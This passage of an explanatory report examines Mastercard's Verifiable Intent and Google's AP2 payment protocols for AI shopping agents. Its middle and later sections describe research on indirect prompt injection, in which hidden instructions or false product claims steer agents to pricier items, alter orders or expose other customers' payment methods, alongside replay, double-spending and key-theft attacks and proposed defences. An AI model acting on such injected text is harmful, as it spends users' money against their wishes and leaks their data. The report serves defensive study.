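Combining transactions makes tiny payments practical. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 requests to a writing service at half a cent each. If each request were a separate card payment with a fixed cost of 5 cents, the fees would come to $100. With vouchers, the service can submit a single claim for the $10 it is owed. Mastercard guarantees the settlement, so the service doesn't have to worry about whether an unfamiliar coffee shop will pay.

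VI is a poor fit for the 2,000 small requests. In autonomous mode, the writing service would have to sign 2,000 orders and the agent 4,000 records. Computers can do this quickly, but it is a lot of evidence for $10 of text. It would be more natural for the coffee shop's owner to sign the overall budget with VI and for the agent to spend it with vouchers.

Mastercard may intend something like this, since it lists VI among the service's components. But in the coffee shop example, a smart contract records the owner's approval, and there is no VI mandate. Neither the example nor the June announcement explains how the two kinds of authorization work together.

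According to Roberts, the service uses x402, an open-source protocol that Coinbase developed from an old idea for payments on the internet. The two sides can use it to agree on a credit card, a debit card, a stablecoin or another way to pay. In late November, EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* reported that Christian Rau, who leads Mastercard's work on digital assets, describes payments between agents as a complement to purchases from merchants, meant for new kinds of frequent, tiny transactions. So a successful launch of Agent Pay for Machines would be little evidence of whether people trust agents to shop for them.

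### A service with a waiting room

Mastercard's June announcement lists 32 participants and supporters, but one is Mastercard's own Merchant Cloud and another is BVNK, a stablecoin company that Mastercard has agreed to buy. The list includes Adyen, Basis Theory, Checkout.com, Getnet and Global Payments, which are five of VI's seven outside endorsers, but not the other two, Fiserv and IBM. The partners were to help "validate priority use cases" and "establish common rules", so some of the rules had apparently not been settled at launch. Adyen's head of agentic commerce, Karan Katyal, said payments between machines were in their early stages.

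PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on 17 September that Mastercard and Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure provider, would roll out a payment option for agents that week. In October, Mastercard published a demonstration titled *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Roberts describes a Mastercard video from that month in which a woman who makes granola bars gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign. The agent buys advertising on TikTok or Instagram, along with images, music and a script.

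The video shows what the tool can do in a case that Mastercard chose. It doesn't show that many small businesses use the tool, or that the agent would have spent the $400 well if left alone for a month. Roberts writes that the tool lets small businesses create campaigns, which suggests a real product, but on its page for Agent Pay for Machines, Mastercard tells interested businesses to contact their Mastercard representative. A small business without one will presumably have to wait. For now, the service looks limited to selected businesses and developers.

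### How much are agents buying?

Mastercard has been enthusiastic about agentic commerce but has given few figures. In *Earnings review*, which covers the second quarter of 2026, its chief financial officer, Mehra (2026), wrote of "live agentic commerce transactions around the world" but did not say how many. He reported that the whole network handled more than 175 billion transactions in the previous year. That is about 5,500 every second, more than the hundreds of agent payments that Visa had completed by December 2025. A million agent purchases a year would be about one in every 175,000 transactions on Mastercard's network.

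Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Focuses on Gains in Crypto And Agentic Commerce* (2026), a report on the same quarter's results, gives no figures for agents. Mastercard handled $2.88 trillion in payments during the quarter and had 3.46 billion cards in circulation, 739 million of them in the United States. If Mastercard finished enabling its US issuers as planned, most of the US cards should be eligible for Agent Pay. Cardholders don't have to pay or decide anything for their cards to become eligible, so the number of eligible cards is a very poor indicator of how much Agent Pay is used.

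The figures and plans for merchants likewise don't show how many have sold something to an agent. Miebach's claim covers every merchant that accepts Mastercard, but only in the sense that an agent could fill in its checkout form. Payment Expert writes that the PayPal integration gives tens of millions of merchants access to agentic commerce. Other companies are working to connect merchants more directly. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* describes an agreement under which Fiserv will add Agent Pay to its software. In September 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Connect, a product that "will help" merchants make their goods visible to agents and support agents' payments.

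Mastercard's executives have become more confident over the year. In early 2026, Miebach said it was hard to predict how agentic commerce would scale, according to Digital Transactions (2026). By October, Lambert called it "a bit of a turning point" and told Roberts that Mastercard was "rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption", which still places real adoption in the future. Visa had predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, so this winter's sales figures should be a good test.

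Mastercard also has a stake in how agents pay. Software can compare fees more thoroughly than a person can, and might choose a stablecoin or a bank transfer if a merchant offered a discount for it. Miebach told analysts that he expects cards to "prevail in an agentic world". According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for the cards their users have chosen, so that users keep their rewards and controls. VI helps a little with this, because the agent can't switch to a card other than the one in the user's mandate.

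### Would shoppers let an agent pay?

Surveys suggest that people are much more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it spend their money. In the PYMNTS research, only 37% would let an agent do the spending. CardRates, a consumer site about credit cards, reports that more than half of surveyed consumers planned to use AI assistants while shopping by the end of the year, but that figure would include people who ask a chatbot for gift ideas and then buy the gift themselves.

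In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Fourez argues that consumers have to gain confidence through experience before they let agents pay for them. If he is right, VI's immediate mode will probably matter most at first. For example, Ana might approve a few finished orders for tennis balls before she signs a $300 limit and lets the agent shop alone.

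## What a valid signature does not prove

If Ana signs the $300 limit and lets the agent shop alone, the store and the network get good evidence of what she allowed but much less evidence of what she wanted.

Suppose Ana also told the agent that she has a sore elbow and needs a light racket. On Monday the agent puts four rackets from Tennis Warehouse in the draft mandate. One is heavy, but the product names don't include the weight, and she signs. On Thursday the agent buys the heavy racket for $249 and the balls for $18. The store is the right one, the racket is on the list and the $267 total is under the limit. All seven checks pass, even though the racket is too heavy for her elbow.

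### Three claims about one racket

Someone looking at this purchase afterwards could make three different claims about it:

| Claim | Evidence in the VI records | True of the heavy racket? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana signed these limits | The signature on L2 matches the key of the phone her bank enrolled | Yes |
| The purchase fell within the limits | The order and the payment satisfy every constraint | Yes |
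| The purchase is what Ana wanted | None | No |

VI can prove that Ana's phone signed the limits and that the purchase complied with them, if her bank enrolled the right phone and the verifiers did their checks. It can't prove that she wanted the racket, because "light" was not one of the limits.

Mastercard's technical documentation describes VI only as evidence that an agent's actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user", which covers the first two rows of the table. The March announcement is less careful. Fourez opens it by asking how we know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked", a standard the heavy racket fails because Ana asked for a light one. Kaushik lists what fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to know: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. The heavy racket would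 pass all three checks.

Mastercard's *Encoding trust* acknowledged in May 2026 that a payment may be technically authorized, but that it is harder to tell whether the agent's actions still reflect what the user intended.

Immediate mode reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the agent had falsely told Ana that the racket was light, she would have approved the finished order on that basis, and her signature would still be valid.

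### Where the meaning gets lost

The agent can lose part of a request while drafting the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants, but for autonomous purchases it requires the agent to repeat its interpretation of the request back to the user. This should catch a limit of $3,000 where Ana said $300. It's less good at catching omissions, because nothing on the screen shows that a condition is missing.

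If an agent misreads a request and the user doesn't notice, the user signs the mistake too. AP2's documentation nevertheless presents signed proof of intent as a direct answer to hallucination and misinterpretation.

The risk grows if a request passes through several programs. Ana's general assistant might pass her request to a specialized shopping agent, and "a light racket for a sore elbow" might arrive as "a racket". An individual draft submitted to the IETF calls this "intent drift", meaning that constraints degrade or diverge as systems translate a request into instructions.

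The agent can also depart from what Ana meant when it chooses among the products the mandate allows. Her list has four rackets, and VI has no way to rank them. If the agent remembers the sore elbow on Thursday, it will pick a light one, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

Both failures can happen without an attacker. But the store has a financial interest in which racket the agent picks, and it writes the descriptions the agent reads.

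### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text. When Ana's agent opens a product page, the store's description joins her request in the model's input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences to obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. The attacker can type the text directly into the chat or put it in a web page or product description. The second form, called indirect prompt injection, matters more for shopping.

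Developers have tried training models to ignore such text, marking outside material with special delimiters, and having another model review the agent's actions. AP2 doesn't rely on any of these. Its documentation assumes that, with agent security as it is, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible".

AP2 has two defenses against injected text that could lead an agent to a bad product. First, the merchant's signature guarantees the integrity of the offer, but this doesn't help if the merchant wrote the misleading text, since it will sign its own offer. Second, verifiers enforce the user's limits, so the worst-case financial and logical impacts are "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly. How well this protects the user depends on how tight the limits are.

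### A narrow mandate and a broad one

AP2's sample sneaker mandate is about as narrow as a useful mandate can be. Compare it with a broad one for household supplies, which allows repeated purchases of anything from 20 stores:

| | Sneakers | Household supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | 1 | 20 |
| Products | One product ID | Anything the stores sell |
| Maximum | $200 | $1,000 in total |
| Duration | 1 hour | 30 days |
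| Most that a store can gain by misleading the agent | $1 above its $199 price | Up to $1,000 in unwanted sales |
| Most that the user can lose if an attacker controls the agent | $200 | $1,000 |

For the sneakers, AP2's reply is convincing against a dishonest store, which can raise its price by a dollar but can't get the agent to buy other shoes. The reply is weaker if an attacker fully controls the agent. AP2 doesn't restrict the delivery address, so the agent could buy the right sneakers and send them to a stranger. The loss could then be the full $200, but no more.

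For the household supplies, AP2 ensures only that the user can't lose more than the budget. Mastercard's May report mentions a viral video in which someone manipulates an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $300 grocery budget would block that purchase but allow a $200 loaf.

The bound also applies to each user separately. If a store misleads 10,000 agents into spending an extra $20 each, it takes in an extra $200,000. Every purchase could be within its limits, and few customers would complain about $20.

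Users can reduce the risk by signing narrower mandates, but then the agent can do less for them. Mastercard also says that poorly defined rules can produce unintended outcomes, while overly rigid ones can undermine the benefits of delegation.

### Basketball shoes

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (January 2026) reported the first published prompt-injection attacks on AP2. They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2025 version of AP2. The user was present and asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

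With ordinary product descriptions, the agent ranked suitable shoes first in all ten trials. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. Ten more trials tested whether a malicious user could get the agent to reveal another customer's data. The agent revealed the data in two trials and partially attempted to in three others.

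The mandates remained cryptographically valid because the manipulation took place before anyone signed. But the experiment was small. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and two in ten with anything from 6% to 51%. The experiment also used only one shopping task, and its product test measured which shoes came first in a list, not which ones a customer bought.

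### Larger tests in September

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on AP2 version 0.2.0. They used Google's sample code for purchases with the user present and made no changes to it. The customers were fictional, and the attacker controlled only the text that a store supplied. They tried to manipulate the agent in three ways:

| What the store's text made the agent do | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
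|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Put a wrong item, price or payee in the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Choose a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73% | 63% to 81% |

The lookup exposed descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. To steer the agent toward a more expensive product, the researchers made a false claim about the products' availability or about which one had replaced the other. The claim contained no instruction, and the resulting order was for a real product at its listed price.

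These rates are closer to a worst case than to an average. The researchers rewrote the attacks over three rounds, which raised the success rate from 32% to 90% for the lookup and from 14% to 56% for the altered order. They also used small, cheap models, though AP2's sample agents are set up to use the same ones. A newer model wasn't necessarily more resistant. The false statements worked 23% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 73% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

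The sample agent's mandates contained no limits. This matters less when the user is present, because AP2 then relies on the user to review the final order. But no real people took part in the tests, so the rates measure what the agent did before a customer could object.

### Which attacks the limits stop

To test AP2's reply more directly, Louck and colleagues collected manipulated purchases from 27 models and ran two of AP2's limits on them, the list of allowed payees and the maximum amount:

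| What the agent did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to the attacker | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| Accepted an inflated price | 534 | A maximum equal to the listed price rejects all of them |
| Accepted an extra item at the same total | 597 | The maximum amount allows all of them |
| Chose a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejects all of them, but a generous one doesn't |

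This is decent support for AP2's claim, at least for users who set tight limits. The inflated purchases cost $401.35 instead of $349, so a user who had signed a $500 limit would have paid the extra $52.35.

The researchers didn't apply AP2's limit on line items. It would probably have caught many of the extra items, but not an accessory that the store had bundled with the main product under a single ID.

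The hardest case is a more expensive product on the user's list. If Ana's list includes a $150 racket and a $249 racket, and false text leads the agent to buy the $249 one, the purchase meets every type of limit in VI and AP2.

### How well do newer models resist?

Some models now resist injected commands quite well. When Louck and colleagues injected explicit instructions to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models followed them in 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models followed them in 52% and 59%.

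False facts worked much better. The researchers tried them on two sets of scenarios, the second of which had 32:

| Model | Steered, first set | Steered, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67% | 100% |

Across 27 models from six organizations, the false facts in the second set worked 72% of the time. They are hard to resist because a shopping agent has to rely on most of what it reads about products. A model can learn to ignore instructions from a store, but it couldn't shop if it ignored every claim about stock or sizes.

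Claude Opus 5 did better. It checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, or proposed another product. The problem may therefore shrink as developers train models to verify such claims, but the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a more capable model isn't automatically more skeptical. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, and those may do better or worse.

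Tests on Google's consumer assistant suggest that safeguards can also depend on how the text arrives. The assistant rejected a misleading sentence all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all 12 trials where it fetched a web page containing it. When the researchers removed the sentence from the page, the assistant never recommended the expensive product in 12 trials. A premium version identified the page as a prompt injection test in one trial, but followed the false claim in 11 of the other 12.

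None of this helps a merchant or bank that receives a VI record, because the record identifies the agent by its key, which doesn't show how easily the model can be manipulated.

### A defence and its cost

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which mostly checks the purchase instead of trying to detect suspicious text. It has a separate mechanism for each kind of manipulation:

- **Lookups.** The agent no longer supplies a customer's email address to find payment methods. It gets a single-use token tied to the current session, so it can't ask for someone else's.
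- **Altered orders.** The agent's software saves the products and prices it was shown. Ordinary code then compares the final order with this snapshot and checks the quantity, currency, total and payee.
- **Steered choices.** If the user hasn't stated a budget, the software looks for the cheapest product that meets the request. If the order costs more, it asks the user to confirm.

The first two mechanisms blocked the attacks they were designed for and rejected no legitimate purchases in the tests. They also need little computing power. The tests ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, and the checks don't call a language model. A secondary scanner that looks for suspicious text wrongly flagged 12% of a varied set of harmless cases.

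The comparison with the snapshot accepted all 68 orders in which the choice had been steered, as it should have, because the products and prices were genuine. The confirmation rule flagged all 68, but it also interrupted the user on all 16 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right one and the user had stated no budget.

When the user did state a budget, the rule triggered no prompts for the eight legitimate requests. Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage. That seems too optimistic, because a budget also removes the prompt for a manipulated purchase that stays within it. Ana has signed a $300 limit, so if false text steers her agent from a $150 racket to a $249 one, A-VIP won't prompt her.

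A-VIP also relies on an honest shopping agent to save the snapshot, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. A real deployment would need to store the snapshot where the language model cannot access it.

### What carries over to Verifiable Intent

Neither team tested VI. How far their results apply depends on which part of the system each attack exploited.

Steering an agent's choices should work almost as well under VI, because the manipulation happens in the agent's reasoning, which VI doesn't affect. The same kind of false claim worked in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another, with no failures in the control trials. A VI verifier would accept the resulting purchase if the product was on the user's list and the price was under the maximum. The success rate would depend on the model and the length of the list.

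The problem of altered orders applies only partly to VI. In autonomous mode, VI's limits on payees, amounts and line items should stop many of them, as AP2's would. In immediate mode, the user would have to miss the wrong item or price during review for an altered order to go through.

The lookup attack is probably weak evidence about VI. It exploited the way AP2's sample wallet finds payment methods, a step that happens before any mandate exists and that VI doesn't define. Google has accepted the flaw as a bug of moderate severity. But a company that combined VI with the same sample code would inherit the flaw.

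Louck and colleagues are right that VI would neither prevent nor reveal an agent being steered toward a particular choice. But they understate what VI does when they classify it as an audit tool that records what a user authorized and can't prevent a bad transaction. According to Mastercard, verifiers check the enforceable limits at the time of purchase, so a network can refuse a $307 payment that breaks them before the money moves.

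### Would Ana notice?

In Mastercard's consumer figures, only 9% of people are open to letting an agent buy things independently, even with guardrails. Most agent purchases may therefore end with a person approving the order, so it matters whether people read what they approve. Neither experiment can show whether they do, since neither had real shoppers.

Customers who see frequent prompts could easily start approving them out of habit. Suppose that among 1,000 orders without a budget, a store has manipulated one, and in 100 others the customer wants the more expensive product. A-VIP's rule would produce 101 prompts, only one of which would flag a manipulated order.

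Reading the screen carefully helps Ana catch some manipulations more than others. If the agent adds a $40 racket cover to the order, she can see it there. But if false text has led the agent to treat the $150 racket as no longer available, the screen correctly shows a genuine $249 racket from the right store. To notice the problem, she would also need to see the cheaper racket.

Fourez writes that in autonomous purchases, Verifiable Intent lets merchants assess whether they need additional confirmation. But a store that has just persuaded an agent to spend an extra $99 has little reason to ask the customer whether she agrees.

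## Replay, double spending and coding errors

After Ana's agent buys a racket, the signed records remain on several companies' computers, and anyone who can read them can copy them. A copy has the same valid signatures as the original, so the store and the network need other ways to detect when someone reuses an approval or uses it in the wrong place.

### Defences against a copied record

VI and AP2 have much the same defences, which depend on what someone tries to do with the copy:

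| Misuse of a genuine record | Defence |
|---|---|
| Pay for a different order | Both closed mandates contain the hash of the store's signed order |
| Complete an old version of the order | The store compares the hash with its latest signed order |
| Use Ana's open mandate with another agent | The open mandate contains her agent's public key |
| Attach a closed mandate to a different open one | The closed mandate contains a hash of the open one |
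| Send a closed mandate to the wrong recipient | The signed record names its recipient |
| Submit a closed mandate twice | The record contains a single-use number |
| Submit a closed mandate days later | The record has an expiry time |

A recipient can do most of these checks with the records and its own current data. But to tell whether a single-use number has been used before, it has to keep a list of the numbers it has seen. AP2's verification steps don't mention such a list, although the store must compare the order with the current state of the sale, which should stop it from completing the same order twice.

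Expiry times keep the recipient's list of numbers short. VI's closed mandates last about five minutes, so the recipient can delete a number soon afterwards. AP2 makes the expiry time of a closed mandate optional, and the closed mandates in its sneaker example have none. The example also gives the recipient as "merchant" instead of naming Demo Merchant. Another store should still reject the record, because the signed order inside it names Demo Merchant.

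A replay can also happen by accident. If Tennis Warehouse charges Ana $267 and its reply gets lost, the agent may send the record again, as programs often do after a timeout. The store would then charge her twice unless it recognized the number and returned the original result. *APEX* (2026), which describes a separate payment system for agents, tested this kind of retry, and all ten repeated requests got the original payment token back.

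### Two orders under one limit

Double spending is harder to catch than replay because every record is new. Suppose the agent signs the $267 order on Thursday, and a minute later text on a web page leads it to order a different racket from Ana's list, with balls, for $277.

| Check | $267 order | $277 order |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes | Pass | Pass |
| Single-use numbers | New | New |
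| Store and products | On Ana's lists | On Ana's lists |
| $300 maximum | Pass | Pass |

Ana meant to spend less than $300 and has spent $544. No check fails, because the maximum applies to each payment separately.

Tennis Warehouse could notice that both orders came with the same open checkout mandate, but it would lose a sale by objecting. If Ana had approved two stores and the agent had ordered once from each, neither store would have seen both orders. Ana's bank would have, because under AP2 the agent needs a payment token from the bank for each purchase.

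### Why ordinary code has to control the agent's key

AP2 makes the shopping agent mainly responsible for preventing double spending. After signing a closed mandate, the agent must not sign an overlapping one until it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier mandate. The store and the payment companies sign these receipts, and each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it refers to.

A language model can't reliably enforce this rule, since the text that leads it to buy a second racket could also lead it to ignore the rule. AP2 therefore suggests having the model request each signature from ordinary code, which checks the proposed mandate against any still outstanding and signs only if there is no overlap.

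AP2's security chapter assigns the rule, apparently by mistake, to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would be the language model. The chapter on the agent's key assigns the check to deterministic code, which must be the intended design.

The code also needs receipts that the model can't tamper with. Otherwise, injected text could lead the model to record a false rejection of the $267 order, and the code would sign the $277 one. AP2 requires operators to protect the receipts from the model, and the code can check each receipt's signature and hash. A dishonest store could still sign a rejection for an order it has charged for, so the code should wait until the payment side has also rejected the payment mandate before signing the $277 order.

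If a receipt never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the $267 payment went through, and it isn't allowed to sign another order. It can safely resend the same closed mandate if the recipients recognize repeats. Otherwise, it has to ask Ana.

### What the bank and the network can do

The bank can't see whether the agent's code works. If the operator is dishonest, or a thief has the agent's key, the rule against overlapping mandates gives no protection. AP2 therefore allows, but doesn't require, credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens they have already issued.

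The worst-case losses in AP2's design depend on someone using that option. The sneaker mandate has a maximum of $200, but two $199 orders would cost the user $398, and ten would cost $1,990.

A budget limit would make the check compulsory. If Ana's mandate had a $300 budget as well as a $300 maximum, the bank would have to add $267 and $277 and refuse the second payment because the total, $544, exceeds the budget. AP2's budgets are meant for recurring purchases, though, and the sneaker mandate doesn't have one. It would be safer to include a budget in every open payment mandate, or to require providers to treat a mandate without a recurrence limit as valid for only one purchase.

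A running total can also block a legitimate purchase. *ActWithin* (2026), a proposal for limiting wrong payments when an agent pays in batches, notes that AP2 counts approvals and presentations of mandates, not successful settlements. If the bank approves Ana's $267 payment but the payment then fails, the $267 still counts toward the total, and a second attempt would exceed her $300 budget.

### The cost of remembering

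*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) measured the overhead of tracking used mandates in a version of AP2 earlier than 0.2. Every request passes through a verifier program before it reaches the store or payment company. The program checks the signature and expiry time, as well as a single-use number and a hash of the context, which covers the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action.

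They simulated attacks on four versions of the verifier, with a mock store behind it:

| Checks | Same record in the same context | Same record for another task or store |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Misses it | Misses it |
| Those plus single-use number | Stops it | Misses it |
| Those plus context hash | Misses it | Stops it |
| All four | Stops it | Stops it |

The full verifier stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate requests. This result is almost inevitable in a simulation, since a program with a reliable list of used numbers will detect a reused one. The timings are more informative. At 10,000 transactions per second, a check took about 3.7 milliseconds, of which 2.5 were spent on the signature, 0.2 on the context and 1.0 on the list. A verifier has to check signatures anyway, so the extra protection added about 1.2 milliseconds.

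The list grew to about 12 megabytes in a ten-second test, or 100,000 numbers at about 120 bytes each. Lan and colleagues present this as the most memory the list needs at that rate, even if the verifier remembers each number for five minutes, but the list stopped growing because the test ended. Five minutes at that rate would produce 3 million numbers and take up about 360 megabytes, which is still a small amount of memory.

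AP2 version 0.2 covers much of the context check with its hashes and payee limits. Single-use numbers still wouldn't stop the $277 order, because the order's closed mandates contain new numbers. The verifier would have to keep a record that the open mandate had been used, for up to 30 days in VI. If each of 10,000 transactions per second used a different mandate, the record would grow to about 26 billion entries, or 3 terabytes, over 30 days. A card network could easily store this, but it would need a database instead of a small list in memory.

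A database lookup can take much longer than the check itself. *APEX* blocked all 20 replays in its test, but each took about 135 milliseconds. It rejected tokens with invalid signatures in about 20 milliseconds, because it did so before any lookup. A delay of a tenth of a second is tolerable when buying a racket, but perhaps not when making thousands of tiny payments.

### Fourteen weaknesses in AP2

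Even a verifier with a complete list of used numbers can approve the same payment twice if two of the bank's computers receive copies of a record at almost the same moment. Both could look up the record's number, find it unused and approve the payment before either marks the number as used.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) measured how often this happens. A single process never spent twice. With two processes and a gap of 0.1 milliseconds between checking the number and marking it as used, 30% of trials ended in a double payment. The rate rose to 57% with a gap of 2 milliseconds and to 100% with synchronized requests. The standard fix is to check and mark the number in a single step that no other process can interrupt, as the eBay verifier does.

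The same study lists 33 weaknesses in three platforms, 14 of them in AP2. They include races like this one, payment destinations taken from untrusted sources, login secrets stored where others can read them, and programs that identify a caller without checking what the caller is allowed to do. Unlike prompt injection, these weaknesses don't depend on which language model the agent uses.

The evidence for the 14 AP2 weaknesses is less strong than the headline suggests. Louck demonstrated 13 of them by analyzing Google's reference code and ran only one from end to end. The study describes all three platforms as in production, but reference code shows other developers how a protocol works, and a company handling real payments might have written its own code.

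Louck built a defence called PCAT, a program that sits between agents and a platform and checks requests without requiring changes to the platform. It stopped the attacks routed through it in four of the five classes and blocked no legitimate traffic. It only warns about exposed login secrets.

### Forty-eight threats

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, divided an AP2 version 0.2 purchase into five phases and considered five ways of building the system, from one agent on each side to a marketplace or a shared set of tools. They identified 48 threats by listing who could attack each part and what the attacker would need, and rated eight of them high. They found no complete public AP2 deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

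Replay and double spending, which they count as one threat, are not among the eight. With a single agent, the score is:

(8.9 + 4.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.3

The 8.9 is a conventional severity score out of 10. The 4.0 is the total score for ten features specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and use of tools. The 0.97 slightly lowers the result because the attacks are demonstrations, not incidents in live systems. If several agents use the same mandate at once, the 4.0 becomes 5.0 and the result is 6.7, just below the high band, which starts at 7.0.

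This shouldn't reassure a bank much. Misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate has a lower conventional score (8.3) but a higher total (7.2), because that attack depends more on the agent's AI features. This is a reasonable way to rank AI risks, but Ana loses $277 whichever attack is used.

In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50. Part of the agent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with the request, but a change to its prompt has made it too lenient. The store also supplies misleading terms, and the user ends up signing a mandate with an $80 maximum and no payee list. Aviv and colleagues recommend doing the comparison in ordinary code. They also want the trusted surface to show the exact maximum and warn the user if the payee list is missing.

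Two other demonstrations involve companies that share a payment platform, where one company's software can reach functions or data meant for another. The proposed fixes include a signed statement of the caller's identity and role on every request to a tool. If checking each signature took 2.5 milliseconds, as in the eBay test, a purchase with 20 requests would take an extra 50 milliseconds.

### Faults in the rules and faults in the code

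The version labels need some care before anyone combines these studies:

| Study | AP2 version | Mandates it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Before 0.2 | Checkout and payment |
| Louck | 0.2.0, according to the study | Intent, cart and payment |
| Aviv and colleagues | 0.2 | Open and closed checkout and payment |

Version 0.2 has no intent or cart mandates. Louck may have examined older code that was still in the 0.2.0 release, or described the older design by mistake. Either way, it is unclear how many of the 14 weaknesses affect the current mandates.

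A gap in the specification affects even developers who follow it exactly, while an error in sample code affects those who copy the sample. The main findings divide roughly like this:

| Finding | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Banks and networks may ignore overlapping mandates | Specification |
| A receipt isn't tied to the period when its mandate was valid | Specification |
| The text assigns the overlap rule to the wrong part of the agent | Wording of the documentation |
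| Two processes can approve the same payment at once | Code |
| The sample agent for users who are present sets no limits | Sample code |
| The checking part of an agent becomes too lenient | The operator's own system |

According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, the September study of manipulated shopping agents, the sample agent for autonomous purchases sets a payee list and an amount range. AP2 can express these limits, but the other agent doesn't use them. Google's tests confirm that an empty list of limits produces no violations, so a developer who used the other agent's code for autonomous purchases would get no warning.

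The three studies also have different limitations. Aviv and colleagues assume that developers follow AP2's rules for signatures and message formats, so they don't list mistakes in those steps. Most of the AP2 problems Louck found are in code, and an update could fix many of them.

### What maintainers have fixed

AP2 version 0.2 addressed part of the replay problem by setting exact rules for the agent's key, receipts and the ban on overlapping mandates. According to *ActWithin*, the documentation of 20 November 2026 still relies on the agent's side to prevent overlaps. Louck withheld the exploit code until 4 October to give maintainers time to respond. Coralos, one of the other platforms, had fixed one of its 11 weaknesses by the time the study came out. It is unclear which of AP2's 14 weaknesses Google has fixed.

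None of the three studies tested VI. Its open mandates work in much the same way, so the $277 order would probably pass under VI too, unless the network kept a history or Ana had signed a budget. Mastercard's specification includes a security document covering threats, defences and key management. But key management is formally out of scope, so companies that adopt VI will have to decide many of the details themselves. The project had 21 open issues on 20 April 2026.

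### Stolen keys

Someone who steals a key can make new signatures, which is worse than copying old ones. The damage depends on whose key it is:

| Stolen key | What the thief can sign | How long it works if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | Purchases within any open mandate the thief also has | Up to 30 days in VI |
| Key on Ana's phone | New mandates with any limits, for the thief's own agent | About a year, until L1 expires |
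| Agent provider's key, in AP2 | Mandates for any of its users | Until verifiers stop trusting the key |
| Bank's key | Credentials that tie customers' accounts to the thief's phone | Until verifiers stop trusting the key |

A thief with the agent's key and Ana's mandate can buy only the rackets and balls on her list, from Tennis Warehouse, for less than $300 at a time. But the thief's software won't wait for a receipt before ordering again, so only the bank or network can stop the repeat orders.

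A thief could do more damage with the key on Ana's phone than with an agent's key, but the phone's key should be harder to steal, because the agent's key may be on a server that also reads web pages. If the agent's operator uses the same key for thousands of customers, one theft exposes all their open mandates. Aviv and colleagues also warn about keys made with poor random numbers, which an attacker might be able to guess without breaking into anything.

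### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose Ana changes her mind on Tuesday, or learns that someone has broken into the agent. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of purchases, even autonomous ones, and let them manage their active mandates. But deleting a mandate from the agent's app doesn't affect a thief's copy, and AP2 defines no message for telling stores that Ana has withdrawn it.

The purchase is most practically stopped by Ana's bank, which can refuse to issue a payment token or cancel one it has already issued. Tennis Warehouse might still accept the order, but the payment would fail. If a thief has the key on Ana's phone, the bank also has to withdraw her L1 and enroll a new key. The credential format behind AP2 and VI has an optional field for the location where a verifier can check whether a credential is still valid, but this helps only if the bank fills it in and the verifier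 checks.

Replacing a stolen key can also make old purchases harder to prove. Aviv and colleagues point out that a verifier may be unable to check an old mandate after a company changes its keys, unless someone has kept the old public key and a record of when it was trusted. A thief with the old key can sign a new mandate and backdate it, so the date inside the mandate isn't enough. A receipt that the store or payment processor signed at the time is better evidence, since the thief would also need that company's key to forge one.

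## Disputes, liability and consumer law

Suppose Ana finds the $267 charge on her statement and tells her bank she doesn't owe it. VI and AP2 can supply signed records of the purchase, but both leave dispute resolution out of scope, though AP2 specifies how to check the records once someone has collected them. Whether Ana gets her money back depends on payment law and the card network's rules, most of which are older than AI shopping agents.

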